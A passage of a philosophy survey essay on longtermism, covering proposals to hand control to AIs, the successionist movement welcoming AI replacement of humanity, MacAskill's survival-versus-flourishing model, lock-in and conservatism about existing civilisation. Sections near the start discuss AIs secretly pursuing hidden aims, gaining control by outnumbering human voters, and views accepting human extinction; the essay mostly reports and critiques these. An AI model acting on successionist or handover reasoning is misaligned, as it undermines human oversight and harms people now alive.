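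The conclusion depends mostly on those guesses. If they are right, an unguided future would be worth less than 1% of the best one, so a handover with a 1% chance of the best future would be worthwhile even if it otherwise produced nothing. But if the handover also carried a 1% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, its expected value would fall to zero.

Bentham's Bulldog therefore sets strict conditions for handing power to AIs. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. They should be better than the best human philosophers, far more intelligent than people in general, stable in their preferences, and unwilling to fix their current values permanently. They should also have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. An early handover should be reversible, perhaps through a legal process for returning power to humans.

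Philosophical ability is the hardest condition to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers to judge it, but they disagree about many of the questions that the AIs would have to settle. The essay compares human control over a superintelligent AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The analogy is limited because everyone can see who won a chess game, and because a veto would make more sense if the beginner suspected that Carlsen was trying to lose.

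Handing control to AIs would take most decisions away from humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping humans in control would exclude far more beings from those decisions. AIs might gain control just by getting the vote and outnumbering humans, while people kept the resources close to Earth. But whoever decides how many AIs to create would then decide who wins elections.

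In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander argues that people might be better off with aligned AIs in government. He separates this handover from successionism, the belief that AIs should replace humans even if this means killing them or overriding their interests. Rulers currently need workers and soldiers to cooperate. If AI replaces both, a small group of officials could seize power and keep it, and an AI loyal to the public might be the best protection. He compares robot legislators to robot refuse collectors, which people would accept if they did the job better than humans.

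Alexander justifies handover to AIs by its benefits to humans, while Bentham's Bulldog appeals to the good of all future minds. This difference would matter if the AIs decided that the best future was one humans would hate.

*Being Against Handoverism* describes a dispute among people who build AI over whether to hand control to it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects handover, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. The essay finds no approach convincing, including Barak's. It concludes that AI companies mostly know handover is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only alternative that looks no worse is not building superintelligent AI at all.

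### The movement that welcomes replacement

Some people want AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. It was about the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

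Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI can carry it further and create forms of value we can't imagine, we should let it. People at the symposium disagreed about what should happen to humans. Some wanted to merge with machines or upload their minds. A biologist expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, because AIs trained on human writing would preserve something of the human spirit.

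Vox considers the successionist movement highly influential. It cites Google co-founder Larry Page, who accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds, and investors who support effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. These examples show that successionists have powerful supporters, but not how many people in the industry would accept human extinction. Former congressman Brad Carson, who spoke at the symposium, argued that AI should remain a tool.

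The economist Robin Hanson gives a different defence of AI successors in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias. He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks AIs are literally our descendants in the sense relevant to Darwinian theory, because they inherit our culture. One reader replied that people care about particular individuals and about humanity, not about descendants as such. AIs would also be rivals, because they would compete with living people for land, energy and power.

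Vox also objects to successionism on the grounds that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This gives living people a claim that no future achievement cancels, though conscious AIs would have the same claim. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* argues that successionists are inconsistent because they treat humans as expendable while insisting that conscious beings are important. A successionist could answer that consciousness matters wherever it occurs and that AIs might have more of it, but she would then also have to count the consciousness of the eight billion people alive today.

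A commenter on *The memetics of AI successionism* makes the more practical objection that "the AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". Faggella's argument is about an AI that deserves to succeed us, but the AI that took over might be one that a company had built in a hurry to beat its competitors.

### A good successor and a permissible replacement

Even if a successor's future would be better than ours, that axiological claim doesn't imply the deontic claim that anyone may replace us with the successor. A large family might get more happiness out of a house than the widow who lives there, but this doesn't entitle them to throw her out.

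The same AI civilisation could also come about in different ways. It might kill everyone in a week. It might gradually take over the economy while people lost their income and influence. Or people might choose to have no more children, as in Bramble's imagined utopia, and leave the world to AIs when the last person died of old age. If the far future would be equally good in each case, Tonn's condition gives the same answer for all three, because it doesn't depend on the deaths or on anyone's consent.

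Someone can therefore agree with Barnett that an AI civilisation might be full of happy minds and still think it would be a terrible crime to build one at serious risk to everyone alive. They can also think a voluntary succession would be permissible even if the AIs' future would be somewhat worse than ours.

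## Why survival alone does not secure a good future

Humanity or a successor could last for billions of years and still create little of value. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) divides the value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that nothing this century commits us to a future of almost no value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is S × F.

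MacAskill uses 80% for S and 10% for F, which are close to his own estimates. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the best feasible future is certain. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Guaranteeing that survivors reach the best future would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Nobody can do either completely, but raising F from 10% to 12.5% would increase the expected value as much as removing the whole 20% risk.

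The ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

It falls if we are less confident of surviving, or more confident that survivors will do well.

| Chance of surviving (S) | F = 5% | F = 10% | F = 50% | F = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 361 | 171 | 19 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 76 | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| 65% | 35 | 17 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 19 | 9 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The two gains are equal when S, the chance of survival, equals F, the share of achievable value expected if we survive. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill concedes that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. But if F is only 10%, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above 90% for survival to be the bigger problem. The argument is more vulnerable to optimism about what survivors would build. If F is 80%, survival is the bigger problem for anyone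 who puts the risk above 20%.

The formula also treats S and F as independent, but a world that nearly destroys itself is probably badly run in other ways. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The average risk is still 20%, and the average F is still 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that she did so in the badly run world. She should therefore expect only 1.9% of the achievable value afterwards, which makes her success about a fifth as valuable as it would be if F were 10% in both worlds.

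These arguments do not settle whether work on survival or work on flourishing does more good. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. For example, a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for owning other star systems need governments to agree, and most people have no interest in the subject.

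### Why a near-best future is hard to reach

MacAskill's 10% is a score on a scale defined by gambles. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who gives that score to the future we can expect should be willing to swap it for an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, since the future they score so low might seem wonderful to anyone alive today.

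They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, on an Earth with restored wilderness and hardly any animal suffering. This society could still make a mistake that loses most of the achievable value, and its people might never notice. They might stay in one solar system and leave billions of galaxies unused. They might own digital minds as we own software, even though those minds have interests. Or they might fill space with blissful beings who have no friendships, knowledge or freedom, which would be a great success if only pleasure matters but a disaster if other things matter too.

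Often no choice is safe on every moral view. For example, giving digital minds the vote could lead to rule by a digital majority, which on some moral views would lose nearly everything worthwhile, but on others it would be wrong to deny them the vote.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the factors that determine the future's value may multiply rather than add. Suppose there are five factors, each scored between 0 and 1, and the future's value is their product. Four perfect scores and one of 0.1 give an average of 0.82 but a product of only 0.1. If every score is random, the average product is about 0.03, while the best 0.1% of futures reach about 0.48. The average future then has around 6% of the value of a very good one, even if no one set out to do harm.

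This model assumes that a failure in one respect spoils everything else, which is not true on every moral view. On a view where value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If value has a ceiling, a modest civilisation could get close to it. But if good and bad things have separate ceilings, a vast civilisation with just one star system's worth of misery could lose half the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that a near-best future is easy to reach on only one kind of view, which puts a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, after subtracting the bad from the good. Oddly, on such a view, a million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of happiness would become a mostly great future with the addition of one happy solar system.

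### Whether people would aim for it

People often achieve outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance because they aim for them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to build machines that fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses this example in discussing whether future people would find the best futures by looking for them.

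One hope is that future people's values will converge. They will have AI advisers that can correct factual errors and bad reasoning, which cause many moral disagreements. They may also be rich enough to run out of selfish things to buy, in which case even a weak wish to do good would direct most of their spending.

Forethought doubts that people will come to agree on good values. They already agree about health and wealth, but mainly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Humanity has hardly begun its moral reflection, and small differences in values could grow as it continues, just as two people walking in slightly different directions end up far apart after a hundred miles. The moral progress of recent centuries is weak evidence of future agreement because we judge it by the values it gave us. Much of it also came from people organising on their own behalf, which animals such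 as chickens cannot do. Even rich, well-meaning people might use their galaxies to build temples to a favourite god.

Trade between groups is more promising, and Forethought considers some mixture of partial agreement and compromise the most likely route to a mostly great future. If one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings and another wants the Solar System left wild, both can have nearly everything they want. But if two groups want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, an even split gives each group only half of them. Trade also helps only if at least one party cares about what is really valuable and has something to offer.

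MacAskill wrote in 2022 that he expected the future to achieve less than 1% of its possible value if humanity survives. These arguments moved his estimate of this share, F, towards 10%, and then to between 5% and 10%. Such a large change shows how little anyone knows about F. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising F to 100% would add 396 times as much expected value as guaranteeing survival when F starts at 1%, but only 36 times as much when it starts at 10%.

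Scoring a future as a fraction of the best feasible one can mislead, because the score depends on where we put the maximum. Suppose astronomers found that we could reach ten times as many galaxies as we had thought, but that people would almost certainly waste the extra ones. If value has no upper limit, the best feasible future would be about ten times better, so F would fall from 10% to 1% and the ratio would jump back to 396, even though nothing anyone could actually do would have become more valuable. Comparing proportional changes is safer, since making the future a quarter better is as good as removing a 20% risk wherever we put the maximum. A low score also doesn't mean a bleak future. One reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a tiny fraction of the best sounds barren, when it could describe our own world without any of its harm and pain.

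### The future as a curve

Ord compares proportional changes more generally in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. He distinguishes four simple ways to change the curve and compares them with reducing the risk of an early end.

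Suppose humanity lasts another million years, and its value is 1 unit a year today, averages 10 units a year over the whole period and reaches 16 units a year at the end. The total value is then 10 million units.

| Change | Case | Calculation | Units gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | All progress comes one year earlier | (16 − 1) × 1 | 15 |
| Speed-up | Progress runs 1% faster for good | (16 − 10) × (1 − 1/1.01) × 1,000,000 | 59,000 |
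| Gain | Every year is better by 0.01 units | 0.01 × 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by 1% | 0.01 × 10 × 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Survival | The chance of surviving rises from 80% to 81% | (81/80 − 1) × 10,000,000 | 125,000 |

The figures leave out the 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive. Including it would shrink every row by the same proportion. The first two rows also assume that humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the Sun burns out. If instead our own technology ends humanity, and faster progress makes that happen sooner, the advancement loses 1 unit and the speed-up loses 99,000.

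The value of an advancement does not grow with the length of the future, so Ord, like Bostrom, ranks safety above speed. An enhancement can be comparable in value to reducing existential risk, because both multiply the value of the whole future.

Real enhancements are hard to find. If people would have made the same improvement a century later anyway, the benefit lasts only a century. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it arrive sooner. Ord thinks the best candidates are improvements made shortly before lock-in, when better values could guide everything afterwards.

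### What present civilisation contributes

If quality matters this much, it would be odd to want to preserve present civilisation unchanged. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. Slave-owning societies were often just as unaware of their own wrongs. It may be more valuable to pass on the ability to discover and correct such mistakes than to preserve civilisation as it is.

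Suppose a society makes an error that halves the value of each century it lasts, and has a 10% chance per century of correcting it. The error lasts about ten centuries on average. Over a million years of otherwise constant value, the society loses only 0.05% of the total, whereas it would lose 50% if it could never correct the error.

Open debate is part of this ability, and it is especially important when the victims of an error can't speak for themselves. Moral diversity also helps, because the view that turns out to be right may at first have only a few people to argue for it. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is safe from catastrophe, tolerates many moral views and keeps its options open. He would rather aim for that than for any particular utopia, because we know so little about what the best futures would be like.

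Dividing power among many groups makes the future less of a gamble, but does not by itself increase the expected share of resources that goes to good uses. If one ruler controls all resources and has a 10% chance of having good values, that expected share is 10%. If ten groups hold equal shares and one of them has good values, it is also 10%. Dividing power increases the expected share if groups can trade, persuade each other and copy what works, or if the people who seize total power tend to have worse values than everyone else. The last condition seems likely, given the kind of people who usually try to seize total power.

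A civilisation rebuilt after a collapse might lack some of these features. So might ours, without any collapse, if the wrong institutions became permanent.

### How lock-in could happen this century

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, they describe two main mechanisms for lock-in.

The first is an institution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Human regimes change because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AI can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. A government that had such a system enforce its constitution could, in principle, keep that constitution in force indefinitely.

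The second is the division of space. Attackers would have to cross light years, and defenders could hide the targets behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy them. If this makes star systems easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them, and the values and laws they bring may persist there. The rules for claiming star systems could therefore matter for as long as the stars last.

Earlier events could determine how either of these goes. A dictator whose power is secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and gain access to AGI before those end. A tyranny that would once have been temporary would then become permanent.

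Efforts to survive can also cause lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi imagine terrorists with biological weapons who pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would reduce moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at every later date. In expectation, the future keeps 99% of its value without the government and 95% with it. The government would be worth having only if the risk were above 5%.

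Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule would make sense if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom suggests that they might be, because civilisations that are good enough may keep improving until they are close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may control different parts of space. If only some use their share well, the future's overall value could fall anywhere between the extremes, and even a small shift in who gets what would make a lasting difference.

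One set of proposals would require governments to renew major treaties on space and digital minds regularly, ban claims on other star systems for now, and prevent any single country or company from controlling AGI. A delay can also go wrong if the people in charge when it ends are worse than those who began it.

The evidence for lock-in is mostly argument, since nothing like it has happened before. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists six mechanisms, including immortal rulers and people who redesign their own minds, but says he is not very confident that they will occur. One reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that redesigning minds would make society less stable. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias, argues that MacAskill confuses an immortal power taking over and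 forbidding change with competition gradually selecting the values that spread best. The difference matters for policy, because dividing power protects against such a takeover but could make selection by competition more likely.

### Whether the future is good on balance

The formula S × F gives a reason to survive only if F is positive, and Forethought's supplement assumes that it is. A reader of MacAskill's summary challenged this assumption, arguing that most wild animals may have bad lives and that people might create digital minds in order to use them, without knowing or caring whether they suffer.

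MacAskill replied that wild animals would be a tiny part of a large future. Nobody has yet knowingly made a digital mind, but with all of the Sun's energy output, digital minds in our solar system alone could outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one. If so, whether the future is good or bad overall depends largely on how those minds fare.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz defend cautious optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They find it unclear whether today's world contains more good than bad once we count animals, so they base their case on what future people will want. Many people want others to be happy, and few want suffering for its own sake. Most suffering is a side effect of something else, and better technology may offer ways to avoid it. They add that work to prevent extinction often promotes peace and cooperation, which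 would also improve the future.

Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute is less hopeful. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), he argues that the expected value of humanity's expansion is not highly positive, so longtermists should give more attention to the quality of the future. Factory farming supports his doubts. Few people want animals to suffer, but many want cheap meat, and as humanity grew richer it bred many more animals in worse conditions.

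Whether survival is worthwhile may depend on how bad the worst futures are. Suppose a good future is worth 1, a bad one is worth −b, and u is the probability of the bad one if humanity survives. The expected value of survival is positive only if u is less than 1/(1 + b). If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, u must be below 50%. If it is ten times as bad, u must be below about 9%, and if it is a thousand times as bad, below about 0.1%.

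Survival looks much worse if there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if a happy solar system already comes close to that limit, any chance greater than about one in 10²² that someone fills the reachable stars with misery would make survival bad in expectation. Few people would accept that conclusion, which counts against this kind of limit. But whether the future is good or bad in expectation can depend on moral theory, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

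If F were −10% instead of 10%, removing MacAskill's 20% risk to survival would lower the expected value of the future from −0.08 to −0.1. Tracking asteroids would then be harmful from a far-future point of view, although it would still protect everyone alive. Improving the future would still be valuable, as long as it didn't also raise the chance of surviving into a bad future.

Later generations will know more and might be able to end a future that turned out badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little, because the worst futures are likely to be run by people or machines that don't care about the suffering they cause. The option is most useful to a society that can still recognise its mistakes and act on them, but that society is less likely to need it.

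## Whether present civilisation has value for its own sake

Someone who values present civilisation only for its effect on the far future must also value saving lives today only for that effect. Beckstead worked out some of what this implies. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, we ordinarily think the main benefit is the child's better life. She will also grow up to be a more productive worker, her parents will have more free time, and her school will spend less on teaching her. Each of these helps other people, who help others in turn. Beckstead calls these later benefits ripple effects and thinks they could far outweigh the benefit to the child if they continue for long enough.

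Saving a life in a rich country may have ripple effects that do more for later generations, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Beckstead wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". He also came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was much less important relative to other causes than he had believed, because he expected it to do little for the far future.

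### The passage on rich and poor countries

In 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, quoted the passage about rich countries and argued that such thinking reinforces racial subordination. Some longtermists also found the passage objectionable. They thought such a troubling conclusion needed strong evidence, and that Beckstead should at least have added that saving lives costs far less in poor countries.

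Beckstead's defenders replied that "other things being equal" already covers the cost. If saving a life costs $1 million in a rich country and around $4,000 with bednets, the ripple effects of saving the life in the rich country would have to make it more than 250 times as valuable for the money to do more good there. Beckstead was giving a tenth of his graduate stipend to charities that fight global poverty. He was considering only consequences, so the passage is about which outcome is better, not whom a government should save. He suggests that helping people alive today in predictable ways may often be better advice than trying to benefit future generations.

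The claim about ripple effects could also be wrong. In the twelfth century, the same reasoning might have favoured saving people in what is now Turkey, which had engineers such as al-Jazari and was far ahead of Britain. But Mongol invaders later wiped out much of that progress. Favouring rich countries today could also increase inequality, which may make the world less stable.

The reply about cost doesn't answer a common objection to the passage. Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, who differ only in how much they will contribute to economic growth. The rescues cost the same, so Beckstead's reasoning favours the more productive person. Many people would think both have an equal claim to be saved.

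### Extra weight for people now alive

On the total view, the welfare of both people in the water has final value, just as future people's does, so total utilitarians do not see living people as mere tools for producing a good future. But the view gives living people no extra weight for being alive now.

We could simply add some. If we round the number of people now alive up to 10 billion, or 10¹⁰, the weight they would need to match the future is easy to calculate:

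- on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, 10¹⁴ / 10¹⁰ = 10⁴, so each living person would have to count as much as 10,000 future people
- on the main estimate of 10²⁴, 10²⁴ / 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴, so each would have to count as much as 100 trillion

Even the smaller weight is hard to accept, because it would justify saving one person today by burying waste that would kill 9,000 people two centuries from now.

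A more modest bonus rarely changes what to do. On Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 assumptions and the restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 future lives and about 0.008 living people, while $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 living people. Bednets do more good only if each living person counts as much as about 6,000 future ones. If the risk from AI is 10% instead of 0.1%, no bonus makes bednets the better choice, because AI safety then saves more living people than bednets do.

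A bonus can change which of two options is better when they are already close. For example, on the low estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives, finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.3 lives per $100, so bednets become the better option if living people count more than 12 times as much as future people. But few of the comparisons are that close.

Giving living people extra weight also misses part of what people mean when they say that present civilisation matters for its own sake. If each living person counted ten times, replacing us with eleven times as many equally happy people would still be an improvement. The extra weight increases how many people it would take to make replacing us an improvement, but it doesn't explain why we would be worth keeping.

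To isolate that question, suppose a switch could painlessly remove everyone now alive, along with their institutions and cultures, and put in their place the same number of slightly happier people, with an equally rich culture and an equally long future. On the total view, flipping the switch would make the world better. Apart from whether it is permissible to harm people in this way, we can ask whether the switch would destroy something valuable that the newcomers would not replace.

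### Keeping valuable things that already exist

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate his argument with Michelangelo's statue of David. Suppose Michelangelo could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying David and reusing its unique material. Cohen would keep David, because someone who happily made the exchange would be treating the statue as a container for beauty rather than valuing it as the particular thing it is.

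Cohen also thinks that a thing can matter because of its relation to a particular person. A bride may keep her wedding dress rather than exchange it for a better one, because she was married in it. Pugh and colleagues suggest that both kinds of reason could apply to replacing one generation with another. These reasons would count against pressing the switch, because the newcomers would be different people with no connection to us.

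It is hard to explain why valuing a thing for its own sake should mean wanting to keep it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines someone who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is equally valuable in the same way. It is not obvious that she has much to regret, even if she valued the lost dress as more than a means to something else. Nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever. A pleasant sensation is valuable for its own sake, yet we would gladly exchange it for one that felt slightly better.

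Nebel proposes a different basis for conservatism. If a person is worth caring about for her own sake, we have reason to want things to go well for her. Dying is worse for her than living on, but never creating her replacement is not worse for the replacement, who would not exist to be worse off. The replacement's happiness therefore doesn't make up for her loss. This gives a clear reason not to press the switch, though it relies on the controversial claim that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. Nebel is inclined to extend the argument to artworks, ecosystems and friendships, but accepts that others may apply it only to beings who can feel.

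According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacing a valuable thing, though we should still regret losing it, and that justice always takes priority over conservation. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him as declining to say how much weight conservation should have against other considerations. Cohen's view therefore favours leaving the switch alone if the newcomers would be only slightly happier, but it gives no definite answer if they would be ten times happier or if 10²⁴ lives depended on the exchange.

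Most longtermist programmes, however, don't involve this kind of exchange. Preventing a pandemic protects existing people and cultures as well as the far future, so Cohen would have an additional reason to support it. His conservatism conflicts with concern for the far future mainly when a better future would require destroying or transforming something valuable.

### Projects that need people after us

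In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler claims that living people's projects depend on humanity continuing after they die. Suppose a cancer researcher learns that humanity will die out shortly after her own natural death. She will lose no years of life, but she may see little point in working on a treatment that is 40 years away. Someone teaching an endangered language to children might feel the same. If so, future people already matter to us, whether or not adding more of them makes the world better.

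Knutzen (2023) explains in *Unfinished Business* that Scheffler thinks people are attached to humanity as a way of life with a culture and history, not just as a biological species. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. According to Nebel, Scheffler adds that we can value only things we are acquainted with. This would explain why the slightly happier newcomers are no substitute. We may know they would be happy, but we are not yet attached to them.

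This argument makes the reason to preserve something depend on whether people care about it. Nebel objects that we have reason to preserve a great work of art that nobody appreciates, or a wilderness that nobody has visited. Similarly, if everyone alive stopped caring what happened after their deaths, Scheffler's reason for wanting humanity to continue would disappear, though it seems more natural to say that these people had overlooked a reason.

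Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also bases conservation on attachment, but emphasises that breaking an attachment is painful. This fits easily with the total view, because the pain counts in the sum. The pain is a good reason not to demolish a neighbourhood people love, but if the switch removed everyone at once, nobody would be left to feel it.

Scheffler's argument also allows some replacements of present civilisation. Cancer research needs human patients, but a mathematician might be content for an AI to finish her proof. People who mainly want others to continue their work may therefore have less reason to reject a successor than people who want their grandchildren to have good lives.

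### The value of the species

Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value as a species. This claim helps people who think that creating happy people doesn't make the world better but still want to say that extinction would be bad. Knutzen counts Frick among the philosophers who try to combine these beliefs. Similarly, someone who values tigers for their own sake wants the species to survive but doesn't have to think the world gets better with every extra tiger.

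But if the 80 million survivors of Parfit's 99% war kept the species going, this value would remain intact until the last 1% were killed too. Someone who relied on Frick's claim alone would agree with Parfit that the last step is much worse, without estimating how many people might live in the future. But she would need another reason to object to the first 7.92 billion deaths.

It is also unclear what gives the species its value. If it is valuable because humans can reason, make art and act morally, another species with the same abilities should be just as valuable. To justify preferring to keep *Homo sapiens*, Frick seems to need something like Cohen's view that we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing rather than replace it with something equally valuable. But Pugh and colleagues point out that this view is hard to apply to humanity as a whole, because particular humans exist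 now, but it is not obvious that "humanity" is a further existing thing that we could conserve.

The final value of the human species is a reason to leave the switch alone only if the newcomers belong to another species or are AIs. In that case, it is a reason even if they would be worthier than us.

### Unfinished business

In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested that it would be a shame for humanity to end now because it has started long-term projects that it hasn't finished. He rejected the idea that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he thought our "biological and spiritual adventure" was worth continuing. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference rather than a principle that others had to accept. Knutzen tries to turn that preference into a reason that could apply to everyone.

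Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value an activity can have over time. Some activities are worth continuing but have no overall goal. Art may be one of these, since it is hard to say what would count as completing it. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and Knutzen calls the value of getting closer to such a goal progress-value. Extinction would cut off this progress, which began only recently. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old.

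This value is meant to be separate from welfare. Knutzen thinks it would be worthwhile for people to find out how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if the discovery made nobody happier. Now suppose humanity could either survive for a long time while discovering little, or reach its full cultural potential and end sooner. The longer future might contain more total welfare but be less meaningful. If the choice seems difficult, welfare is probably not all we care about.

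Knutzen thinks some important tasks are not reasons for humanity to continue. Feeding everyone may be more important than launching another space probe, but if there were no people, nobody would go hungry. Justice and food are reasons to improve people's lives if humanity survives, while knowledge can also be a reason to want humanity to survive.

A critic might compare this to a chain of people holding lights that form a beautiful pattern visible only from space. If nobody ever sees the pattern and the participants get nothing out of making it, the exercise is pointless. Scientific progress that improved nobody's life might be pointless too. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but replies that science is different because people pursue it for good reasons and find meaning in taking part. This reply is persuasive about the value of science to the scientists themselves, but it gives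 less support to the claim that completing science has value beyond its benefit to anyone.

The argument also applies only while there is something left to finish. Extinction would not be bad for this reason if humanity had completed all its worthwhile projects or had never begun any. Knutzen accepts this, since extinction could still be bad for other reasons. This limit also means that unfinished projects can't produce the enormous values that come from adding up future lives, because once people understand nature, understanding it for another trillion years adds no more progress.

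If the newcomers inherited our libraries and continued our research, pressing the switch would not set this work back. Knutzen says that the value of progress doesn't depend on which people make it. It is harder to say whether a non-human successor could finish the work on our behalf. Knutzen compares humanity's projects to a relay race in which early runners share in their team's victory even if they die before the finish. An AI that completed physics would achieve the goal, but we might not consider it part of our team.

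### Testing for status quo bias

All these arguments could be ways of defending something we prefer only because we are used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current situation. They describe a study of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group chose what they already had, while fewer than 6% chose what the other group had.

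Bostrom and Ord suggest detecting the bias by asking about a change in the opposite direction. Many people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. Most of them would probably also think that lowering it would be bad. They seem to believe that the present level happens to be about the best of a wide range of possible levels. This could be true, but they need to explain why. The LessWrong page *Reversal test* applies the same reasoning to people who oppose longer lifespans, and quotes Bostrom and Ord's concession that supporters of the status quo can often meet the challenge.

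We can apply the test to replacing us with slightly happier people. Someone who refuses this switch would surely also refuse to replace us with slightly less happy people. If she thinks both switches would make the world worse overall, she seems to believe that we are exactly as happy as people should be, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

Cohen has a good reply to this. He claims that particular valuable things deserve to be kept, not that what exists is the best possible, so he can admit that the replacement would be more valuable. If human nature had evolved differently, he could say, we would have had reason to preserve that nature instead, so there is no coincidence to explain.

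The reply doesn't prove that he is right, because someone with a status quo bias would also defend whatever happened to exist. A better way to separate the principle from the bias is to consider valuable things that nobody has had time to get used to. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo can make Eve without destroying David, but immediately after finishing Eve he thinks of a better statue that would require destroying it. They think the case for replacing Eve is intuitively much stronger than the case for replacing David. Yet Eve also exists and is beautiful, so if only existence and beauty mattered, we should be almost as reluctant to lose it. David's long history seems to explain much of the difference.

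Something's history may be a good reason to keep it. Bostrom and Ord allow that people may become attached to what they have without being irrational, but they think an ethical judgement should do more than report what the judge likes. Scheffler's argument is therefore easier to defend as an account of the reasons that attached people have than as a claim about which future would be best. Frick's view can also pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test if he claims only that our species is valuable. A claim that no other possible species could be as valuable would be suspicious, since ours is one of a vast number that might have evolved.

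Unfinished business is less vulnerable to the test because it favours change. But the projects humanity has already begun may not be the most worthwhile, and people who have spent their lives on a project are likely to overrate it.

### What each argument protects

Present civilisation includes people, institutions and cultures, and the arguments do not protect all of them equally.

| Reason | People now alive | The human species | Institutions and cultures |
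|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight | Yes, but enough future people can outweigh them | Only through the people in it | Only as far as people benefit |
| Cohen's conservatism | Yes, as particular people | Yes, if it counts as an existing thing | Yes, if they are valuable |
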